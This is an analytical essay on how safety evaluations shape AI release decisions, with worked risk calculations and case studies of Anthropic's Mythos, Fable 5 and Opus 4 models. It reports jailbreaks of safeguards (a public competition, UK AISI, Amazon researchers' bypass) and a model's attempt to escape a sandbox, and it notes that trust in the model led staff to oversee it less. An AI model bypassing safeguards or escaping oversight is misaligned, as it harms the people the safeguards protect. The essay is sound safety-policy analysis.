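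Often a developer already has a test and somebody improves it. If the developer was already releasing models that passed, catching more of the dangerous ones lowers the risk, whatever the developer would have done without a test. Suppose the improved test flags 95% of dangerous models and still passes 90% of safe ones. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the risk to the public falls from 0.047% to 0.017%. But at 40%, the old test was too weak to permit any release. A pass on the new test lowers the estimated risk to 0.045%, so the developer now releases in 56% of cases and the risk to the public rises from zero to 0.025%. The improved test should therefore be compared with the decision under the old test, which may differ from the decision with no test.

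A funder who supports testing across the whole industry will encounter developers with both kinds of default. If one developer is at 5% and another at 20%, each with one model, then without the original test there is one release and a total risk of 0.060%. With the test, there are on average 1.6 releases and a total risk of 0.066%. Total risk rises slightly, while the risk per release falls by about a third. Whether that is a success depends on whether the funder wanted less danger or more benefit for the same danger.

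Developers rarely publish their defaults, but their rules give some clues. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic asked whether an evaluation could "rule out" or "rule in" a capability threshold. If a developer needs a rule-out result before it can release without extra safeguards, its default is caution, and a good test tends to result in more releases without them. If it adds safeguards only after a rule-in result, its default is to release without them, and a good test tends to result in more safeguards.

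### Free information and the developer's own payoff

In both worked cases, the developer itself is better off with the test. Suppose a release gains the developer 1 unit and serious harm loses it 1,000. Releasing at risk *r* has an expected payoff of 1 − 1,000*r*, which is zero when *r* is 0.1%. Not releasing has a payoff of zero. With a 5% chance of danger, the test raises the expected payoff from 0.41 to 0.68. With a 20% chance, it raises it from 0 to 0.29.

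This is an instance of a general theorem, of which the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. If information is free and the decision maker knows how accurate it is, using it never lowers the decision maker's own expected payoff. The developer could always ignore the result and stick to its default, which would earn it the default payoff. It departs from the default only after a result that makes the other choice look better. Write U(a) for the payoff from action a, and x for the test result. Then

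Σ P(x) × max E[U(a) | x] ≥ max Σ P(x) × E[U(a) | x]

where each maximum is over the possible actions. On the left, the developer picks the best action after each result. On the right, it has to pick one action for every result, which is the same as choosing without the test.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem in the early 1950s about choosing between two tests. If adding random errors to the results of one test can reproduce the other, then every decision maker does at least as well with the first, whatever its beliefs and goals. The converse also holds. The improved test above meets this condition, because randomly misreporting about 16% of its flags and 2% of its passes turns it into the original test. Many pairs of tests don't meet it. A test that catches more dangerous models but raises more false alarms may suit one developer and not another.

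Good's theorem assumes that information is free, so a developer may reasonably skip a test that delays a product by three months. The theorem also covers only the payoff of whoever makes the decision, which here is the developer and not the people a model might harm.

### What happens to people with a stricter line

Suppose members of the public get the same benefit from a release as the developer but count serious harm as twice as bad, at 2,000 units. Their acceptable-risk line would be 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. When the default is release, the test helps them more than it helps the developer. With a 5% chance of danger, it raises their expected payoff from −0.19 to 0.49 because it stops some releases they didn't want.

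When the default is to hold the model, the test leaves them worse off. If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, its expected risk after passing is 0.062%, which is below the developer's line but above theirs. Their expected payoff falls from zero to −0.18. They would prefer that the developer did not run the test, even though it is accurate and the developer uses it honestly. People who gain nothing from a release would lose from any test that allowed it.

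A better test can fix this. If it catches 95% of dangerous models, a model that passes has a risk of 0.024%, which is below both the developer's line and the public's, and the payoff to the public becomes 0.39. A regulator could also make the developer use the public's line, under which the original test would not have permitted the release. People with a looser line than the developer's can lose when a model is held back. For example, someone who would accept a risk of 0.5% to get the model loses out whenever the test makes the developer hold back one with a risk of 0.30%.

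An outsider deciding whether to support a more accurate test should consider the models that would pass it. If the developer would otherwise have held those models back, and they are still too risky by the outsider's own standard, the better information makes the outsider worse off.

### Developers that start from the wrong estimate

So far we have assumed that the developer's starting belief is right on average. For cases where it is wrong, Trammell, whose model of risk compensation appeared above, suggests that someone who thinks a release is more dangerous than the developer does can try to show this with an evaluation. Trammell lists this among the ways to make AI safer without making the system itself safer.

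His model shows how much such a correction could achieve. The chance of survival is exp(−C/S), with k = 1 and S = 2 as before. A developer that wrongly believes its safety level S is 4 will choose C = 3, thinking its chance of survival is 47% when it is really 22%. If an evaluation reveals the true value of S, the developer cuts C to 1 and survival rises to 61%. This outcome is also better by the developer's own standards, so it has no reason to resist the result once it believes the evaluation.

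A developer can also overestimate the danger. Suppose S is really 4 but the developer thinks it is 2. It chooses C = 1, and survival is 78%. After an accurate evaluation, it raises C to 3, and survival falls to 47%. The developer is again better off by its own standards, but the chance of catastrophe more than doubles. Trammell grants that communicating risk may also backfire to some extent, for reasons other than risk compensation, and this is one way it could.

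Which error is more common probably differs from one danger to another. Trammell notes that many people who work on AI safety think the big developers underrate the risks they create. If they are right, honest evaluations will make release decisions stricter more often than looser. OpenAI's admission that it had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face fits that view, although one case can't settle the question.

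Publishing alarming results and withholding reassuring ones would work only for a while, even for an evaluator who cares only about reducing danger. Once a developer understood the habit, it would treat silence as a pass, so withholding a reassuring result would still loosen the release decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a clear case of test results leading a developer to restrict a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests, was the first the company had published for a model that did not go on general sale, so release was evidently the default for a finished model of this kind.

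The tests that changed the decision were about computer security. Working largely by itself, the model found previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. It solved all 35 hacking puzzles that the company ran from a standard set, succeeding in all ten attempts at each. On a harder benchmark of 1,507 known weaknesses in real software, it reproduced 83% on the first attempt, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. Its failures included an attack on a simulated industrial control system and an attempt to find new ways out of a well-configured sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

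Because of these findings, Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the preview had gone to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Because access was limited to vetted partners, Anthropic monitored their use for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, although it planned to block them for models on general release.

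Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it judged the catastrophic risks to be low. Somebody who had read only the policy would have predicted a general release. The test results influenced the decision through a judgement about cyberattacks that the policy didn't contain, which makes it harder to forecast a developer's behaviour from its documents.

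The same model is also a smaller example of favourable evidence loosening a decision. Early signs of its ability worried Anthropic, so for the first time the company held an early version back from wide internal use until it had passed a 24-hour review of its behaviour. It passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. They found it so reliable that they gave it more freedom and checked on it less often than earlier models. The system card describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would because people trust the expert with harder climbs. Part of that trust reflected a real improvement in the model, so staff were offsetting a mitigation as well as responding to better evidence.

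### Claude Fable 5

Two months later, on 9 June 2026, the company widened access by releasing a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, went to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that requests on some topics, including cybersecurity, go to a weaker model instead.

The release of Fable 5 needed both a mitigation and a measurement of how well it worked. The underlying model had not turned out to be less dangerous. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new pair, Mythos 5 without safeguards built a complete working exploit in 88% of trials on an old version of the Firefox browser, up from 71% for Mythos Preview. The protection had changed, and Anthropic called its tests of that protection "essential" to establishing that Fable 5 was safe enough for general release.

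Several teams tested the safeguards. In a public competition that rewarded breaking them, people made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two tricks that worked on a single task. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their ordinary safeguards.

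The competition is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Its participants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after the system blocked them, and they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Even weak safeguards could have done well against attackers with these handicaps, and real attackers might have fewer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, did better with skilled staff. Within hours it had a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. It could not yet get the model to complete long attacks reliably, but it was still working on this when the company released Fable 5, so the evidence was favourable but incomplete.

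Biology tests, by contrast, led Anthropic to restrict the same release. In one exercise, teams of a biologist and an AI specialist used the model to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggested that the model could substitute for some scarce expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model still fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but that this was much less clear than for earlier models. It allowed the release but added classifiers that restrict advanced biology research in Fable 5.

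### When an outsider disagrees

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* dates the order to 12 June. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. To comply with the order, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

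Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. The company had said at launch that it did not expect its safeguards to be perfect, so the discovery gave it little reason to raise its estimate of the risk. The statement also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official instead blamed the company's response to problems with the release.

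The government may have had a stricter line than the company, or the same line and a higher estimate of the risk. The public record doesn't show which. More testing can resolve a disagreement about how dangerous a model is, but two parties with different lines may still disagree about whether to release it after accepting the same results. Unlike the members of the public in the example, the government could impose its own decision.

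The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again from the next day. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says government researchers who tested the safeguards found both the old and the new ones "extraordinarily strong", so the test results alone don't explain why the government changed its mind.

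## Finding out how the release rule treats uncertainty

The developer in the last section compared its expected risk, an average over everything it thought possible, with the acceptable-risk line. Many real release decisions depend instead on how sure the developer is that a system is safe, or that it is dangerous. Better measurement makes the developer more certain, and the release rule determines what the developer may do as a result.

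### Three rules and one calculation

Suppose a developer's best estimate of a system's risk is a median of 0.01%, so the developer thinks the actual risk is equally likely to be above or below that. The developer is 95% sure that the actual risk is at most *f* times the median. If *f* is 10, there is a 5% chance that the actual risk is above 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. An error by a given factor is then equally likely in either direction, so the 5th percentile is the median divided by *f*.

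With a line of 0.1%, the developer might follow any of these rules:

- Under the *expected-risk rule*, it releases a system if the expected risk is no higher than the line.
- Under the *proof-of-safety rule*, it releases a system only if the 95th percentile is no higher than the line. It has to be 95% sure that the system is safe enough.
- Under the *proof-of-danger rule*, it releases a system unless the 5th percentile is above the line. It holds a system back only when it is 95% sure that the system is too dangerous.

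The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of the risk is σ = ln *f* / 1.645. For a lognormal quantity,

expected risk = median × exp(σ²/2)

When *f* is 10, σ is 1.40 and the expected risk is 2.66 times the median. When *f* is 3, σ is 0.67 and the expected risk is only 1.25 times the median. (It is above the median because a risk ten times higher adds far more to the average than a risk ten times lower takes away.)

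Suppose better measurement lowers *f* from 10 to 3, and the developer expands as far as its rule allows. Under the expected-risk rule, the highest permitted median is 0.1% divided by 2.66 when *f* is 10, and 0.1% divided by 1.25 when *f* is 3. Under the proof-of-safety rule, it is 0.1% divided by *f*, and under the proof-of-danger rule, it is 0.1% times *f*. The expected risk is the median times 2.66 when *f* is 10, and the median times 1.25 when *f* is 3.

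| Rule | *f* | Highest permitted median | Expected risk | Chance that actual risk is over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 10 | 0.038% | 0.10% | 24% |
| Expected risk | 3 | 0.080% | 0.10% | 37% |
| Proof of safety | 10 | 0.010% | 0.027% | 5% |
| Proof of safety | 3 | 0.033% | 0.042% | 5% |
| Proof of danger | 10 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 95% |
| Proof of danger | 3 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 95% |

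Under the expected-risk rule, better measurement gives the public more benefit at the same expected risk. If risk is proportional to the number of users, a system whose median risk stays the same while the uncertainty narrows can serve 2.1 times as many people without raising expected risk. A larger share of the systems released at the limit turn out to exceed the line, but they exceed it by less.

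Under the proof-of-safety rule, the same improvement permits riskier releases. The developer's best estimate can now be as high as a third of the line, up from a tenth, so the expected risk rises by more than half. Under the proof-of-danger rule, the improvement makes releases safer, because the best estimate can now be at most three times the line, down from ten. The expected risk falls to about a seventh of what it was, though it is still nearly four times the line. If measurement were perfect, *f* would be 1 and all three rules would permit a risk of exactly 0.1%.

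The proof-of-safety rule gives an unusual result when uncertainty is extreme. If *f* is 100, the rule permits a median risk of 0.001%, but the expected risk is 0.050%, higher than when *f* is 10. The 95th percentile doesn't reflect how bad the worst 5% of cases could be, and with this much uncertainty those cases account for most of the average. Lowering *f* from 100 to about 15 therefore reduces the expected risk, but lowering it further raises the risk. When a danger is poorly understood, better measurement may make people safer even under a strict rule.

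### Who has to prove what

Developers don't publish percentiles, so the practical way to tell which of these rules a developer follows is to look at who bears the burden of proof. This is only a rough guide, partly because most frameworks apply that burden to a capability threshold rather than to the risk that remains after safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues' safety case is closest to the expected-risk rule because it compares expected harm with a threshold, although their cautious inputs add a margin. Anthropic's May 2025 policy followed the proof-of-safety rule. To keep a model under its ordinary protections, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. This meant it had to map the likely threats, gather strong test evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, make serious attempts to draw out its full ability with safeguards off, and forecast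 how much it might improve before the next tests. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. A footnote anticipated a long period in which the company could not demonstrate that a model was close to the threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

Other frameworks lean toward the proof-of-danger rule, which puts the burden on whoever would have to detect the danger. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, read five companies' documents from between late 2023 and early 2025 and inserted the words they thought were missing. For instance, Google DeepMind's extra mitigations applied to models "reaching" a critical capability level, which in practice could only mean models the company had assessed as reaching it. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, no extra mitigation follows. A company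 can partly offset this by triggering mitigations well below the capability level it worries about.

Anthropic's current policy keeps a burden of proof on the developer, but mostly as a recommendation to the whole industry. In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research as "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. A score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks would have led the company to rule out parity with an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. None of the 16 technical staff the company surveyed thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and concluded that it did not adequately support the "very low" rating, citing problems with the rigour of the argument. METR did not have to show that the risk was high. Under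 a strict proof-of-safety rule, the failed argument would have been enough to hold the model back, but Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer acting because it could no longer show that a risk was low. Anthropic's policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction.

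According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the decision began with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided in advance to put its next frontier model under ASL-3, even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed those protections. It wanted them working before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them.

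The tests of Opus 4 were then worrying but inconclusive. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only 8 to 10 people each, and none of the six other developers it checked had run such a trial. Anthropic later reported that people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The second score was 2.53 times the first, below the company's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times, and every plan still contained critical failures.

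A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. The best estimate for Opus 4 was below that, but the top of its range, 76%, was above it. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%, give or take 11 points, so the top of its range, 53%, was well below 70%. On this test alone, the proof-of-safety rule would have put Opus 4 under the stronger protections and left Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ones, which is what Anthropic did. Under the expected-risk rule, Opus 4 might have stayed under the ordinary protections too.

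The company also had evidence that was harder to quantify. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, though it still made errors that would stop many attackers. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the specific worry was that the model might help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon. Anthropic wasn't certain that the model could do this but had not ruled it out.

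Anthropic released Opus 4 with the kinds of safeguards it had planned in 2024, including misuse classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and searched forums and black markets for others. To protect the weights, it used more than a hundred security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under that limit, which gives the company a chance to notice.

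Anthropic described the decision as provisional and said it might relax the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A better test could therefore have led to weaker safeguards, as the calculation for the proof-of-safety rule implies. But in February 2026, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much danger Opus 4 and its successors posed. It didn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much laboratory work depends on practical know-how, and it could test only stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

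OpenAI's pause on Astra was also a precaution, but further tests quickly resolved the uncertainty. Testers can let a model attack real software in a closed environment, but they can't ask volunteers to build a pandemic virus.

### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the first policies of this kind and led the rewriting of Anthropic's, uses the term "grey zone" for the range in which a developer can no longer make a good case that risk is low and can't yet make a compelling case that it is high. In the calculation above, this is the gap between the proof-of-safety rule and the proof-of-danger rule. When *f* is 10, a developer can prove safety only if its best estimate is at or below 0.01%, and critics can prove danger only if it is above 1%. The grey zone between them covers a hundredfold range of risk. When *f* is 3, it runs from 0.033% to 0.3%, a ninefold range. (In general,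 the top of the zone is *f*² times the bottom.)

Better measurement leaves fewer systems whose risk can't be confidently placed above or below the acceptable line. It shows that some systems a cautious developer would have restricted are acceptable, and that some a permissive developer would have released are not. Which effect matters more depends on which kind of developer is deciding what to do with the uncertain systems.

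The early policies made little allowance for such a gap. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company would add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, which meant the company could no longer argue that risk was low but still hadn't established that it was high. The company took precautions because its rule required proof of safety, but it was too uncertain to make a strong case to others, who wanted proof of danger before they acted.

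Karnofsky concludes from this that a company shouldn't commit in advance to pausing alone when it can no longer prove safety. He expects a company to lose that ability long before it can convince others of the danger, and thinks a pause in between might look like a false alarm while competitors carried on. This was part of the reasoning behind Anthropic's 2026 policy. It is a serious argument about pauses, but governments sometimes act without compelling proof. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a single report of a jailbreak that the company considered narrow.

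### A trial with 153 novices

Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come, and which had not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results. Neither named the trial, but it was probably the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped to fund. This is uncertain because the paper came out six days before Karnofsky described the results as forthcoming.

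The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to the internet and leading AI models, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

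Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

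If a developer's limit were a doubling of success, an estimate of 1.4 would pass under the expected-risk rule. It would fail under the proof-of-safety rule because the range extends above 2, and pass easily under the proof-of-danger rule because the bottom of the range is below 1. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but hardly anyone completed the core tasks, so the main comparison was too weak to be conclusive. A trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success on those tasks.

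Even so, the result changed people's estimates. A co-author's account of the trial, published by METR (2026), reports that most specialists and skilled forecasters had expected a larger effect and that several lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after the forecasters saw the results and each other's predictions. This is a kind of fall in *f*, although forecasts can also converge because people defer to one another.

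The trial was a poor guide to the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn more generally that assessments that rely on practical know-how as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for a bomb. The trial also dated quickly, because four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

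### What a safety margin buys

A *safety margin* is the distance that a rule requires between the best estimate and the line. The proof-of-safety rule requires a tenfold margin when *f* is 10 and a threefold margin when *f* is 3. The expected-risk rule requires margins of 2.7-fold and 1.25-fold for the same values of *f*, only enough to account for the fact that underestimating the risk adds more to the expected risk than overestimating it by the same factor subtracts.

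One argument for a larger margin is that developers don't know everything that could go wrong. Collman and colleagues compare frontier AI development to walking into a minefield. Most frameworks deal with the risks that developers can detect, and few allow for the ones they can't. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that mature industries assume they have probably missed something. They want AI developers to put numbers on the unknown risks too, and to stop if the total is too high.

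Anthropic has since found a hidden fault of this kind in its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting that disabled the biological classifiers for outside contractors from May 2025, when the ASL-3 protections began, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and the same setting turned off the logging that might have revealed the problem. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. Tests of how well the classifiers resisted jailbreaks could not have revealed that they weren't running. The company later raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said other faults of this kind were now more likely.

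Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic still went on to release Claude Fable 5.1, so either the higher rating was below its acceptable-risk line or the company did not treat this uncertainty as a reason to hold back.

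A margin that the developer calculates from its own stated uncertainty gives less protection against such surprises. Suppose the developer believes *f* is 3 when a fair allowance for ignorance would make it 10. The proof-of-safety rule then permits a median of 0.033%, and the expected risk is 0.089%, more than three times what the rule would allow if the developer used 10. A regulator may therefore prefer a fixed margin, which doesn't shrink when the developer reports more confidence.

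A margin that does shrink has the advantage of giving the developer a reason to pay for better tests. In the worked example, lowering *f* from 10 to 3 lets the developer more than triple the permitted median, and operators in some other industries have increased output by reducing their margins in this way. Under the proof-of-danger rule, the developer must cut the permitted median by 70% after the same test, so a company that cared only about output would prefer not to run it.

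The incentive works only if a plausible test result would change the decision. Since it released Opus 4, Anthropic has automatically required ASL-3 for models of similar or greater ability. It saves its expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it means the most capable models get less of the testing that would show how dangerous they are.

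### What a safety margin costs

Margins make developers hold back systems that are worth releasing by the developers' own standards. The developer from the last section gains 1 unit from a release and loses 1,000 from serious harm, so a system with an expected risk of 0.05% has an expected payoff of 0.5. If *f* is 10, the 95th percentile of the system's risk is about 0.19%, and the proof-of-safety rule forbids the release. Requiring safeguards has smaller drawbacks than requiring a hold, but Anthropic's classifiers, for example, use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

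A developer may also be unable to measure its margin. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with enough buffer that a model could grow sixfold in scale before reaching a dangerous level. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead.

For more capable models, the required protection may be more than any single company can provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that concludes that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A company that has promised such security has to stop, break its promise or persuade itself that its model is below the threshold, and Karnofsky says he felt pressure to do the last of these. A company that announces strict margins and then abandons them makes its next promise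 harder to believe.

These objections are much stronger against a pause than against a safeguard. Anthropic reports that it put the ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost. If Opus 4 was harmless, the main losses were some computing power, staff time and blocked questions. A long pause on the same evidence would have caused far greater losses. It therefore makes sense to require little proof of danger before adding a safeguard with such small losses, and more before halting development.

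The trial's co-author, writing for METR, similarly recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and run large trials about twice a year instead of before every release. This requires that a company can tighten its safeguards after release if a trial shows they are too weak. A company can do that if it keeps the model on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, it needs its margin before release.

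## Judging what evaluations and interpretability can establish

How far a developer can narrow its uncertainty about a system depends on what its tests can show. A test of ordinary size can show a good deal about common failures. But the failures that matter most for an acceptable-risk line are rare, and a test that finds none of them may barely change the risk estimate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer wants to show that its system gives in to fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. It tries n requests, and the system refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is

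(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. With any higher rate, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1 in 100, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

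A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs some 4,700 trials to support the same figure. If the developer fixes the flaw instead, the earlier trials tested a different system, so strictly the count should start again.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. For example, a system that fails once in a million requests would almost certainly pass all 3,000 trials. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the trials, so 95% confidence doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

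### From failures per prompt to the chance of disaster

The line in the worked examples is a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm from a whole release. To test that directly, a developer would need about 3,000 comparable releases without a disaster. Nobody has those, so developers test something smaller, such as the answer to a prompt, and argue from there. The simplest version of the argument is

expected disasters = attempts × failure rate × chance that a failure leads to disaster

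Suppose people make 2,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a system, 1 in 1,000 gets past the safeguards, and 1 in 100 of those ends in serious harm. Serious harm would then be expected 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years. If the line of 1 in 1,000 applies to a year of use, this system's risk is twenty times the line, even though its safeguards fail in 1 in 1,000 attempts. To meet the line, the failure rate would have to be 1 in 20,000, and showing that would take 60,000 trials without a failure.

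The last factor in the formula is usually the least certain. If experts think that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 successful attempts would end in serious harm, the developer could need anywhere from 6,000 to 600,000 clean trials. Testing more prompts can't narrow that range, because the chance of serious harm depends on laboratories, police work and the attackers' skill.

What counts as a trial also matters, because an attacker who fails can reword the request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker who tried 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The relevant trial for a persistent attacker is therefore the whole attack, which is why Clymer and colleagues measure the hours it takes to get round the safeguards.

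Published results don't always make clear whether a failure rate is per prompt or per answer. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which the company flagged 4 of 328 test prompts. That supports a failure rate of between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts. But the company sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users.

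The trials also have to be independent. Test writers often make many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction from survey sampling divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones. The bound is then roughly 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 1,000.

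Finally, a bound on test prompts applies to real prompts only if the two are alike. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. However, the real questions came mostly from ordinary users, and a set of attacks should look different from ordinary use. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

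### How much a clean result should change the estimate

The rule of three gives a ceiling, but a developer deciding on a release also wants to know how far a clean result should change its mind. Kaur's paper, published in July 2026, answers this with the likelihood ratio, the multiplier on the odds of danger used earlier. If the dangerous kind of model fails at rate p and the acceptable kind at half that rate, the ratio for n clean trials is

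[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ exp(−np/2)

The rarer the harm, the closer this value is to 1, and a value of 1 would mean no evidence. The table gives the number of clean, independent trials that Kaur calculates are needed to meet each of four standards of evidence.

| What the clean result achieves | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
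| Leaves a dangerous model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds of danger tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds of danger a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The second row uses the rule of three again. The third row takes more trials because an acceptable model also fails occasionally, so a clean result is only modest evidence that a model is acceptable.

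Which row a developer needs depends on how likely it thought the model was to be dangerous before testing, and on how much worse it considers an unsafe release than a needless delay. In the earlier example, a clean run of 520 prompts was not enough for a developer to release a model it had given a 20% chance of being dangerous. At the same harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need a clean run of about 1,830. A regulator that started from even odds, and thought an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, would want the hundredfold cut in the last row.

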